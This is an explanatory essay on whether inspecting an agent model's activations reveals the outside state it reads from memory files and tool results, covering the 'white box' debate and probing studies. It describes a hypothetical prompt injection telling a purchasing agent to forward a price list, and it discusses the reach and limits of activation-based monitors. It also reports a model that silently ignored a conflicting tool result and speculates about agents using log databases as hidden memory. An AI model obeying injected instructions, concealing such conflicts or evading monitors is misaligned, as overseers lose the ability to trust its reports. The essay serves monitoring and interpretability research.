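# Whether reading a model's activations captures the outside state it reads back

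## How outside information reaches a language model

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a passage is. A program can use it to produce an answer, an essay or working code by repeatedly picking a continuation and adding it to the passage. A language-model agent combines a language model with ordinary software that acts on the model's output by running commands, searching the web, saving files or placing orders. Agents keep much of what guides them outside the network, in instructions, documents, tool results and saved notes.

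Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behavior from the numbers inside it. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the field's successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. Agents are harder to explain. If much of what steers an agent is stored in files and databases, inspecting only the network may not be enough to explain what the agent does. One argument is that it is enough, because outside material affects the model only by passing through the network. Judging that argument requires some knowledge of how the network takes in and processes that material.

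### One forward pass

The network takes numbers as input, so software first splits the text into tokens, which are short chunks such as a common word or a piece of a rarer one. It then replaces each token with its index in a fixed list called the vocabulary. A forward pass is one run of the network from those indices to a prediction of the next token.

The network has a stack of layers and maintains a long vector, called the residual stream, at every token position. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes the residual stream as a memory that all the layers share. At the first layer, the vector encodes little beyond the identity of the token at that position. Each layer then adds to the vector. One part of the layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier positions, and another part transforms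 the information already there. Halfway up the stack, the vector at the word "it" may carry information about which company "it" refers to.

Write $r_{\ell,i}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $i$. At the last layer $L$ and the last position $n$, the network rescales the vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix $W_U$, the unembedding matrix. That gives one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

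$$P(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(r_{L,n})\big).$$

The network's activations are the $r_{\ell,i}$ and the other intermediate numbers it computes. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the small open model that Aghzal and colleagues studied, has 28 layers, so a text of 1,000 tokens gives 28,000 residual-stream vectors, each with thousands of entries.

The forward pass outputs a probability for each possible next token. A separate step called sampling then picks one token, either at random in proportion to the probabilities or by a stricter rule, such as always taking the most probable one. The software appends that token to the text and runs the network again, so an 800-token answer takes roughly 800 forward passes. A single request to a model (a call) can take thousands.

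The key-value cache avoids recomputing every earlier position on every pass. For each token, each layer's attention computes a key and a value. A later position compares a vector of its own with the earlier keys to set how much weight each earlier token gets, then takes in the weighted sum of the values. Later tokens never change the keys and values of earlier ones, so the software can store these once and reuse them on each new pass.

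### What survives a call

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, describe the model as a memory-less function, $f(p) \rightarrow a$, from a prompt $p$ to an answer $a$. Answering a question doesn't change the weights, and the network has no other place of its own to put a record. If a second question depends on the first, somebody has to put the first exchange into the new prompt. Chat products do this without showing it, which is why a chatbot appears to remember the start of a conversation.

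Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that, by default, the developer's program sends the full conversation with each request. The program can include invented earlier replies from the model, because the model has no separate record to check them against. Anthropic is also testing an option to keep the conversation on its servers, where it expires five minutes after the last request.

Some of what the network computes on one call can outlast that call, because providers keep the key-value cache. According to OpenAI's documentation on prompt caching, the cache stores key and value tensors (arrays of numbers), and a later request can reuse them only if it begins with exactly the same tokens under the same settings. For OpenAI's recent models, a developer can choose a minimum lifetime of 30 minutes or 12 hours. Apart from rounding differences, the network would compute the same numbers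 again from the same opening text, so the cache saves time and money but gives the model no information about the past that isn't in the resent text.

A session is a series of calls that share one running history. When the session ends, that history is lost unless software has saved it. In a blog post that VentureBeat quoted, Anthropic wrote that for agents, "each new session begins with no memory of what came before."

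### How a scaffold assembles the context

The context is all the text the model receives for one call. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines it as the set of tokens included when sampling. The software that assembles the context is the scaffold. Many engineers call it a harness, and van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent as a model plus a harness.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, goes through one scaffold in detail. Codex is OpenAI's programming agent. Suppose a user types a single line asking for a diagram in a project's README file. Before that line reaches the model, a good deal of other text goes in ahead of it:

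- a system message, general instructions for the agent, and definitions of the tools it may call;
- a description of the sandbox (the restricted area where commands run), including which folders the agent may write to;
- any standing instructions from the developer or the user, collected from several files;
- the current folder and the type of command shell.

The model's output may then be a request to run a command, such as one that prints the README. The model can't run the command itself, so the scaffold runs it, appends the printed text to the context and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user. Codex only adds to the end of the context, so each prompt is an exact prefix of the next, and the key-value cache can reuse the computation already done for that prefix.

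In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents, such as a company database, and places the passages it finds in the model's context. Other scaffolds give the model file paths or web links and let it request what it needs. With Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the model can write a query over a large database, store the results and look at only the first or last few lines, so the full data never enters the context.

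Memory notes are also files. In Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model produces a structured request to create, view or edit a file in a memory directory, and the developer's application carries it out. In a later session, the scaffold's instructions direct the model to view that directory before anything else. The application returns the file's contents as a tool result, and the note becomes tokens like any others. The application controls what text it sends back, and the mechanism doesn't guarantee that this text matches what an earlier session wrote.

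All of this has to fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one call. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls for one request, so scaffolds prune the context. The usual method is compaction, which replaces a long history with something shorter, in many scaffolds a summary that the model writes. Codex now uses a version of compaction that includes an encrypted item, which developers can't read in the saved history. Other systems keep the full record outside the context window. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that stores every event in a log there and lets the scaffold fetch parts of it. Every tool in that design has the same interface, `execute(name, input) → string`, so it returns only a string however much work it does.

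### The agent loop in symbols

Aghzal and colleagues write the whole cycle in a few equations. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$, such as a web page or a command's output. The scaffold converts it into tokens $x_t$ and updates a history state $h_t$. A policy $\pi$ chooses an action $a_t$, and the action changes the environment $\mathcal{E}$:

$$x_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t), \qquad h_t = u(h_{t-1}, x_t),$$
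$$a_t = \pi(h_t, x_t), \qquad \mathcal{E}_{t+1} = f_{\text{env}}(\mathcal{E}_t, a_t).$$

The changed environment yields the next observation, $o_{t+1}$, and the cycle repeats.

The forward passes happen mainly inside $\pi$. The update $u$ is mostly ordinary code, but it also involves the model when the model summarizes its own history. $f_{\text{env}}$ covers everything else, including the operating system, a database, a script, or the person who answers an email. The history state $h_t$ is also broader than the context. Aghzal and colleagues use "memory" for both the current context window and longer-term stores, including knowledge in the weights and documents in external collections. The network receives only the external material that the scaffold has turned into tokens for that call.

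### Ways of reading activations

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read one property from a model's activations. To build a probe for whether a text recommends a supplier, the researcher would record activations on many texts that do and many that don't, then fit the classifier to tell the two groups apart. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without such labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Researchers hope that each entry stands for a recognizable concept.

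In activation patching, a researcher replaces some activations in one run of a model with those from another run and checks whether the output changes. If it does, those activations helped cause the output. A successful probe alone can't establish this because it only reads activations.

Several newer methods turn activations into words. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, compares three of them:

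- The logit lens treats a middle layer as if it were the last one. It applies $W_U$ to $r_{\ell,i}$ and lists the tokens with the highest scores.
- An activation oracle is a language model that takes in an activation together with a question in plain English and writes an answer. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained such models on varied question-answering tasks so that they could handle questions unlike those in training.
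- A natural language autoencoder is a pair of models. One writes a description $z$ of an activation $r$, the other builds a reconstruction $\hat r(z)$ from the description alone, and training pushes down the error $\lVert r - \hat r(z)\rVert^2$.

The Anthropic paper on global workspaces introduces the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. It estimates how a small change to an activation would affect the model's current and later output, averaged over a thousand prompts, and lists the words that the activation makes more likely.

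Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that readable descriptions of a model's activations sometimes include false claims about the text the model was processing. If the text is about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. Even when such details are wrong, the theme is usually right.

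All of these methods start from the activations of particular forward passes, so an inspector needs either a recording of those activations or the weights and exact context to rerun the passes.

### The supplier example

Suppose a company uses an agent to buy parts. On Monday the agent reads an email from a supplier and saves the note "Supplier B is preferred" to its memory directory before the session ends. On Tuesday the agent runs a script over 10,000 price quotes. The script prints "B", and the scaffold saves that result to a file. On Wednesday the agent starts a new session, reads the note and the saved result, and places an order with Supplier B.

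Wednesday's context contains the scaffold's instructions, the request to order parts, a four-word note and a one-letter result. It contains no text from the email, the quotes or the script, which are still in the loop's $\mathcal{E}$ unless someone has deleted them.

An inspector with the model's weights, every activation from every forward pass of Wednesday's session, and all the tools above could look for a representation of the note while the model composes the order. They could also patch in activations from a run where the note names Supplier A and see whether the order changes.

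The manager who has to approve the payment may have other questions. Did Supplier B send Monday's email, or did someone else? Did the message give a reason for the preference, or did the agent supply one? Did Tuesday's script compare total cost or only unit price, and did it process all 10,000 quotes? The inspector has a complete record of the session in which the agent placed the order, but it's not yet clear how many of these questions the inspector can use it to answer.

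## The argument that everything passes through the forward pass

The inspector in the supplier example has a recording of every forward pass in Wednesday's session, and the network had no other way to take in the supplier note. That suggests an argument that the recording is enough:

1. External state affects what the model does only by entering its context.
2. Whatever in the context affects the output does so through activations.
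3. An inspector can record the activations in full.
4. The inspector can interpret the recording.
5. What matters for safety lies in what the model does.

If all five premises hold, an inspector who reads the activations will find everything about the external state that matters for safety.

The argument is a reconstruction. The authors discussed below defend or attack individual premises, and none of them puts forward all five together.

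### Which premises are facts and which are bets

Premise 2 is a fact about the architecture. Apart from token positions, each layer's only input is the residual stream, so the layer-12 vectors at all positions determine everything the later layers compute. Suppose the inspector runs the model once with a note that names Supplier A and once with the real note, then copies every layer-12 vector from the first run into the second. From that layer on, the two runs are identical and produce the same probabilities. This works for any two texts with the same number of tokens. It confirms that the note acts through activations but doesn't show how.

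Whether premise 1 is true depends on what "does" means. In a narrow sense, the model only computes probabilities for the next token. With the weights fixed, those depend only on the tokens in the context, so premise 1 is also an architectural fact. In a broad sense, what the model does includes consequences such as a deleted file or a placed order, and premise 1 is false whenever the model requests a command whose effect depends on a file it hasn't read.

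Premise 5 has the opposite problem. It's plausible that safety depends on which orders an agent places, but much less plausible that it depends only on token probabilities. The argument needs "does" to mean the same thing in both premises, and neither meaning makes both true. A defender could argue for the narrower conclusion that activations capture everything about how external state influenced the model's choices, whatever happened afterwards. That avoids the ambiguity but still requires premises 3 and 4.

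Premise 3 is true for anyone who has the weights, but storing the activations takes a lot of space. Each residual-stream vector in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 3,584 entries, so its 28 layers produce about 100,000 numbers per token, or 200 kilobytes at two bytes per number. A context of 100,000 tokens would take about 20 gigabytes, not counting the other intermediate values. Saving the exact context and recomputing the activations when needed takes less storage. A company that rents a model over the internet usually gets only text back, in which case premise 3 is false.

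Premise 4 depends on research that may not succeed. Current tools can read some properties from activations, but they also make mistakes, such as including false details in the descriptions that natural language autoencoders produce.

### The dispute over "white boxes"

It's easy to move from premise 3 to premise 4 without noticing the step, and a dispute in 2023 was partly about that step. That September, Nora Belrose, who led interpretability research at the nonprofit EleutherAI, published "AI pause will likely backfire", an essay against a moratorium on AI research. Belrose called brains black boxes because nobody can observe most of what goes on inside them, and neural networks white boxes because developers can read and change every number inside them. Belrose and Quintin Pope developed the argument in a second essay, "AI is easy to control", which put the risk of human extinction from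 AI at about 1%.

The access matters to Belrose because of gradient descent, the standard training method. It computes how a small change to each weight would affect the model's performance, then adjusts all the weights slightly to improve it. If a network contained a secret plan to harm people, the circuitry for that plan would be part of the same computation. Belrose argued that training would almost surely weaken that circuitry, even if nobody knew the plan was there, because the plan wouldn't help the model score well.

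Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, asked everyone to stop using the terms "white box" and "black box" and say what they meant instead. Byrnes offered two statements that both sides should accept. The first is that developers can view any of a language model's weights and activations and run gradient descent on the weights, which nobody can do even with a mouse brain. The second is that if a model reliably outputs "apple" after a certain prompt, it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why it didn't output "banana". By comparison, if an airplane tends to pitch left in thin air, its designers can probably find out why much sooner.

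The statement about access is premise 3, and the one about "apple" is a reason to doubt premise 4. Kaj Sotala, commenting on the post, was more hopeful and guessed that researchers would have a rigorous toolkit for such questions in less than a decade. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, another reply to Pope and Belrose, argues that being able to read and change activations doesn't give people control over what an AI thinks about, because they don't know what each weight represents.

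Belrose answered Byrnes that the argument holds "as long as we're using some kind of white-box optimization" to align the model. A white box in this sense is something an optimizer can adjust, whether or not a person can explain it. This use of the term is coherent, but it doesn't support premise 4, because the manager who has to approve Wednesday's payment wants an explanation and gradient descent produces only new weights.

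Backpropagation, the method that computes gradient descent's adjustments, can trace the order for Supplier B back to the tokens of the supplier note and estimate how much each token contributed. It can't trace the order any further back, because Monday's email and Tuesday's script aren't part of Wednesday's network computation. Pope and Belrose also wrote that developers have full control over an AI's "sensory environment", meaning the text, images and other input it receives. That is a reasonable description of a laboratory test, but when a purchasing agent reads email, anyone who knows its address controls part of its input.

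### How much activations can contain about the outside

Premises 1 and 2 together describe a chain:

$$\text{external state } E \;\to\; \text{context } C \;\to\; \text{activations } A \;\to\; \text{action } Y.$$

The arrows mean that each item depends on earlier ones only through the item just before it. Once the context is fixed, changing a file on the disk does not change the activations.

Information theory has a standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The entropy $H(E)$ is the uncertainty about $E$ in bits, and $H(E \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains on average after someone learns $A$. The mutual information is the difference:

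$$I(E;A) = H(E) - H(E \mid A).$$

For any chain of this kind, the data processing inequality holds:

$$I(E;A) \le I(E;C).$$

Under the data processing inequality, processing can lose information about a source but can't add any. This partly supports the argument, because any information the action $Y$ carries about the outside store $E$ must also be in the activations $A$, so $I(E;Y) \le I(E;A)$. It also limits the argument, because the activations can't hold more information about the store than the text did.

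If each of the 10,000 quotes is a five-digit price, the full list can contain up to about 166,000 bits. Tuesday's script printed "A" or "B", so its saved result can reveal at most one bit about that list. On Wednesday the model may represent the letter "B" in thousands of numbers across 28 layers, but even a perfect interpretability tool could get at most one bit about the quotes from them.

This calculation leaves out what the model learned in training. If its training data included news stories about Supplier B, the activations could contain facts about the company that are not in the context. If we include the weights $W$, the inequality becomes $I(E;A) \le I(E;C,W)$. But the additional information comes from training and does not include what happened on Monday or Tuesday.

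In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues applied the same inequality to probes. They worked with BERT, an earlier language model, and grammatical properties such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. BERT computes its activations from the sentence alone, so the activations can't contain more information about the grammar than the sentence does. They also assumed that no two sentences give the same activations, which would mean the activations contain exactly as much information as the sentence. They concluded that, in a certain sense, probing "may not be a well grounded enterprise at all."

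Their assumption seemed safe to them because there are far more possible vectors than sentences, but in 2020 they had no proof that a trained network keeps every sentence distinct.

### Different prompts give different activations

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, supplied a proof for the type of network that most current language models use. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Write $r(s;\theta)$ for the vector at the last token of prompt $s$, after the final layer of a network with weights $\theta$. Their theorem states that, with probability one,

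$$s \neq s' \;\Longrightarrow\; r(s;\theta) \neq r(s';\theta).$$

The theorem has several assumptions:

- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- Every component of the network is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that rules out sharp corners and rounding.
- Training starts from random weights drawn from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training runs for a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

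The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. A single setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different vectors shows that it isn't zero everywhere. Nikolaou and colleagues find such a setting by having one attention head put nearly all its weight on the first token where the prompts differ. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same vector. A gradient descent step can't flatten a region of weight space with volume into a set without any, so the probability is still zero after training. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so this holds for all of them.

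A person can still build exceptions by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same initial vector. To check real models, Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from web text, code and other sources, compared the last-token vectors of every pair (about 5 billion comparisons), and found no matches. They set the threshold for a match at a distance of 0.000001. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the closest pair was 0.62 apart.

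Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts from activations. Their algorithm begins at the first position and tries tokens until one reproduces that position's recorded vector, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token GPT-2 Small had received, in an average of 28 seconds. The algorithm needs the vectors at every position. The theorem implies that the last vector alone identifies the prompt, but they left an efficient way of recovering the prompt from it to future work.

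The smoothness assumption deserves some caution, because computers store numbers with limited precision. Each vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, so at 16 bits per entry it can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, which allows more than $2^{67{,}000}$ texts of 4,000 tokens, so some of those texts must share a last-token vector. But nearly all of those texts are gibberish that nobody will ever type, and an inspector who has the vectors at every position has much more information.

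von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, measured how rounding affects real prompts. With activations at full precision or rounded to 8 bits, no two prompts in the samples collided. Rounding activations to 4 bits produced a small number of collisions, mostly in deeper layers. The hardest pairs also became harder to tell apart as contexts got longer, which matters for agents because their contexts can run to many thousands of tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues had found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights and not the activations.

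*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that a transformer is invertible only when its input has to be language. It isn't invertible on arbitrary vectors, because several of its operations map different numerical inputs to the same output.

If an inspector has the activations at every position, the theorem turns the inequality for fixed weights into an equality, $I(E;A) = I(E;C)$. The network loses no information from the text, so Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information can't be why a probe fails.

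The argument holds only for information that reaches the prompt. Suppose the inspector trains a probe on Wednesday's activations to detect whether Monday's email really came from Supplier B. A genuine email and a forged one could both have led the agent to save "Supplier B is preferred". Wednesday's session would then have the same context, and therefore the same activations, in either case. No probe could tell the two cases apart, because the information was lost when the agent wrote the note, before Wednesday's first forward pass.

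### What reading activations adds to reading the text

If the activations contain the same information as the text, the inspector might as well read the text, which is shorter and already in English. The best reply is that information can be present and still be out of practical reach. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code. They have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from them. The paper therefore measures what a limited set of predictors $\mathcal{V}$ can extract from $X$ about $Y$:

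$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average error, in bits, that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve when it sees $X$, and $\varnothing$ means that it sees nothing. Decoding a message raises the usable information, so the paper says that computation can "create" it, and even that this invalidates the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets, more carefully says that processing makes existing information easier to use without creating any, so the inequality still holds for ordinary mutual information.

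A probe is a limited predictor of this kind. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only simple classifiers, they may easily predict a property from layer 15 that they can't predict from raw tokens. Pimentel and colleagues similarly wrote that the field needed a formal definition of "ease of extraction".

The most useful thing to extract from the activations is how the model interpreted the text. The model could process the supplier note's "Supplier B is preferred" as a standing instruction, a fact about the company's past purchases, or a claim by someone with an interest in the sale. A person who reads the note can't tell which, because the answer depends on the weights as well as the words. The activations may show it. An inspector with the weights and the exact context could in principle get the same answer by recomputing everything, but a probe would make it much easier.

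A related debate arose in 2023, when programs such as AutoGPT began to chain many model calls together. Optimists about these "scaffolded" models noted that their parts exchange plain English, so people can read the goals and plans that pass between them. Skeptics answered that a model may not process a phrase the way a person would understand it. Researchers had already found odd strings in the vocabulary of some GPT-3 models that triggered erratic replies nobody could have predicted from reading the strings, which is a good reason to inspect activations as well as text. The skeptics also worried that an agent with access to a database meant for logs might start using it as extra memory, which an inspector could catch only by watching the database too.

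Reading activations is therefore most helpful for questions about the model. It can help establish whether the model treated the note as an order, noticed that it gave no source, or ignored it. The note's truth depends on the supplier, and the activations provide no better evidence about the supplier than the note does.

### One pass and all passes

Everything so far concerns a single forward pass, or a set of passes over one fixed context. In a single pass, given the weights, the activations carry the whole effect of the context on the next-token probabilities. An inspector has to record all of these activations to capture that effect. Much of what a pass uses comes from the key-value cache, so recording only the newest token's vectors would miss most of it.

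The argument about agents needs a claim about all passes together. With a subscript for each step, the chain becomes a loop:

$$E_t \to C_t \to A_t \to Y_t \to E_{t+1} \to C_{t+1} \to \cdots$$

Activations account for the step from $C_t$ to the probabilities from which $Y_t$ is sampled, while sampling, the scaffold and the outside world account for the rest. Suppose the model gives "B" a probability of 0.6 and "A" a probability of 0.4. The activations of that pass are the same whichever token the sampler picks, and the chosen token appears only as an input to the next pass.

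Even if activations explain each pass, all the activations together don't explain the whole run, because the links between passes aren't activations. Recording more passes does help. With Monday's activations, the inspector could study how the model read the email when it composed the note. But a script compared the prices on Tuesday, so no forward pass carried out that step.

Stored text can also change between recordings. Suppose someone edits the memory file on Monday night and changes "Supplier A" to "Supplier B". The recordings of a model writing the original note on Monday and a model reading the edited one on Wednesday are both accurate. The inspector could discover the change by comparing the text of Monday's output with the text of Wednesday's input, without using the activations, but would need the file system's access log to find out who made it.

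## What activations show about documents and tool results

Premise 4, that an inspector can interpret the recorded activations, most needs experiments. To test parts of it, researchers have given models documents and tool results with known contents and checked what they could read from the activations.

### Instructions hidden in a document

Suppose Monday's email to the purchasing agent had included a line telling it to forward the company's price list to an outside address. That would be a prompt injection, an instruction placed in text that the agent should treat only as information. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, tried to detect such instructions from activations. They use the term "task drift" for any departure from the user's task that outside text causes. Their method has four steps:

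1. Give the model the user's request alone, inside a template that asks it to list the requests it is about to carry out. Record the residual stream at the last token.
2. Do the same with the request followed by the outside document.
3. Subtract the first vector from the second at each layer $\ell$:

$$\Delta_\ell = r_\ell(\text{request} + \text{document}) - r_\ell(\text{request}).$$

4. Pass the difference to a linear classifier trained on documents with and without an added instruction.

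The subtraction gives the classifier a baseline for each request, so it doesn't need a fixed list of tasks that users might set.

The training documents were mostly encyclopedia paragraphs, and the instructions added to them were harmless, such as trivia questions. The test set included malicious requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Abdelnabi and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, which here is the probability that the classifier scores a random document with an injected instruction above a random document without one. Guessing gives 0.5. On six open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, the best layer scored at least 0.99.

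A classifier could get a high score by detecting a sudden change of topic or a question. To rule this out, Abdelnabi and colleagues compared two sets of documents containing the same on-topic questions. Documents in one set included an instruction to answer the question, while those in the other had the question as part of the prose, followed immediately by its answer. For the smallest model, AUROC was 0.58 at layer 7 but 0.997 at layer 23. The later layers therefore seem to represent whether the model treats a sentence as an instruction, which is the kind of question activations should help answer.

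The advantage over reading the text was smaller. On the main test set, the activation classifier scored 0.996, and two commercial or open-source text classifiers scored 0.988 and 0.974. On a harder private set of about 13,000 examples, it scored 0.934, below the 0.959 of a text classifier trained on similar data. Retraining the activation classifier on that kind of data raised its score to 0.989. A second version of the detector, which measured distances between activations, gave similar readings whether or not the model obeyed the injected instruction, so it detected that the model had registered an instruction but did not predict what the model would do.

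A later method, the Jacobian lens, needed no classifier trained for the purpose. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 read suspicious search results, the lens listed words that identified them as a prompt injection. This is one example chosen to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how often the lens would miss an attack.

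Ordinary facts in a document can also leave a strong trace in a model's activations. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), a paper on AI for financial research, used 24 sparse-autoencoder features that respond to sentences about risk. Where a document stated a risk, the features' total activation was about 60 times the level for a neutral document when the context was 2,000 tokens long, and about 30 times when it was 128,000. At the position where the model made its decision, the features didn't distinguish the two documents, even at context lengths where the risk changed the model's behavior. Someone who checked these features only at that position would have missed the risk.

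### Which tool result feeds which call

A customer-service agent might look up a shopper and use the ID number from the result to fetch an order, so the second tool call depends on the first. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, tested whether a probe could find such dependencies in the activations of Qwen3-32B, an open model.

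Sun and Kazakov ran the model on simulated retail requests and recorded its residual stream at the end of each tool call. They counted call $j$ as dependent on call $i$ if at least four consecutive characters of $i$'s output reappeared in $j$'s arguments. The 105 runs contained 1,129 pairs of calls, 286 of them dependent. The probe took the vectors from both calls, averaged over seven layers, and predicted whether the pair was dependent. They always tested it on runs left out of its training.

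| What the classifier used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations | 0.869 |
| Activations, trained on shuffled labels (average of 500 trials) | 0.491 |
| Positions of the calls in the run | 0.792 |
| Positions and tool names | 0.823 |
| Positions, tool names and overlapping text | 0.830 |
| Positions and activations from an untrained copy of the model | 0.738 |

The shuffled labels test whether the probe is flexible enough to fit any labels, and it clearly isn't. The other rows are a tougher comparison. Call order alone predicts most of the links, because agents in this test tend to look things up in the same sequence. Activations improve on the simpler methods by about 0.04 to 0.08.

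Activations help more with indirect links, where one call feeds another through calls in between. On these links, the probe scored 0.986, compared with 0.823 for position alone. The probe scored higher than it did on direct links, but part of that improvement may come from an easier set of comparison pairs. The advantage for indirect links also appeared on two other tests in which the agent received results as it went. It disappeared on a test where the model planned all its calls at once, because the order of the calls already revealed the links.

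Sun and Kazakov then changed the tool results. Replacing one ID with another valid ID had almost no effect on the links the probe found, but emptying a result had a large effect. Later calls would not have used many of the swapped IDs, which weakens the first finding. However, the same contrast appeared in a second set of tasks, where Sun and Kazakov held the later calls fixed. The probe seems to track which result feeds which call, not whether the value is right. If it worked on the purchasing agent, it could link Wednesday's order to the saved script result even if the script had picked the wrong supplier.

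They also used activation patching, replacing the activations at the earlier call with those from a run with a different dependency. This slightly shifted what the probe read at a later call but never changed the agent's actual next call. Decoding information with a probe therefore doesn't show that the model acts on it.

### Whether a call is needed, wrong or risky

Whether a model needs a calculator for a sum depends on what the model can do unaided, which can't be determined from the sum alone. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six open models attempt a range of tasks without tools, and labeled a tool as necessary for a task if the model failed. They then trained a probe on 900 tasks, using activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model had started its answer. On 2,250 other tasks, the probe predicted whether a tool was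 necessary with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the model.

Within each of the three difficulty levels, probe scores were still between 0.83 and 0.96, which suggests that the probes did more than tell easy-looking tasks from hard-looking ones. By default, the models called tools far too often. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Sun and colleagues used the probe's prediction to start the model's reply with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool". This cut tool calls by 38% and reduced accuracy by 1.7%.

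The scores are lower in recorded agent runs with many steps. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes on sparse-autoencoder features from the 32 tokens before each action to predict whether a tool was needed. They took their labels from the correct next action in NVIDIA's function-calling dataset, and about half the steps required a tool. The probe was right on 75.3% of steps for GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B. Probes on the raw activations did better, but Tatsat and Shater preferred the features because a person can look up what each one responds to. This helps only partly, because some of the most predictive features had descriptions such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language".

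In a replay of the tasks, GPT-OSS skipped a tool on 34.2% of the steps that needed one. The probe flagged about three quarters of those omissions. This is an advantage of reading activations, because a log of tool calls has no entry for a call the model didn't make.

Tatsat and Shater's second probe predicted how consequential the next tool call would be. Looking something up counted as low risk, creating a record as medium, and logging in, messaging outsiders or running dangerous commands as high. The reported accuracy for GPT-OSS was 90.3%, but 876 of the 987 test calls were low risk, so always answering "low" would have been right 88.8% of the time. The results on high-risk calls are more informative. The probe identified 49 of 69 for GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 for Gemma. Keywords determined the risk labels, so even a perfect score would only show that activations predict those categories. The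 harm a call does can depend on facts that no keyword captures.

Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, studied tool calls that a model had written but software had not yet run. They trained probes on the last token of each call to detect errors, using 18 open models and 750 requests per model. Ordinary software checks can't catch some of these errors, such as a plausible but wrong number in a field that takes numbers. In most models, the probes had AUROC above 0.80 at most layers, with higher scores for larger models. The baseline was perplexity, a measure of how improbable the call was under the model. Its AUROC averaged only 0.62 for models with about 8 billion parameters and 0.80 for those with 70 billion.

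Yeats and colleagues also trained probes on some kinds of error and tested them on others. Many still scored above 0.75, which suggests that they detect something fairly general about incorrect tool calls. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) instead fits a separate detector for each kind of failure, using a small set of neurons. General probes are more attractive for agents, because nobody can list every mistake in advance. But Yeats and colleagues used short, single-turn requests and analyzed only models that got more than 80% of calls right, so the probes had fewer than 150 errors per model to learn from.

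In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) went beyond probing and changed the activations behind the choice between calling a tool and replying in text. In Qwen3-8B, they found a direction in layer 24 that separates requests to "write" code from requests to "discuss" it. Adding this direction in the middle of long customer-service runs produced a tool call on 70.0% of turns where the model would otherwise have replied in text, while adding a random vector of the same size produced none.

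### Putting activations into words

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, and someone investigating a strange order may not know what to look for. Natural language autoencoders avoid this problem by describing an activation in ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built theirs from two copies of the model under study, one to describe the activation and one to reconstruct it from the description. They first trained both copies on summaries Claude wrote of what a model might be processing at the end of a passage, then trained them together on reconstruction. The trained autoencoders recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

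In one of their case studies, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

The transcript shows that the answer and the tool result differ, but not why. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91, from the model's own calculation, contributed more than one for numbers ending in 92, from the tool. This is close to the kind of explanation expected under premise 4, one that shows how a model treated outside information and that reading the text could not have supplied,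 but confirming it took a second method.

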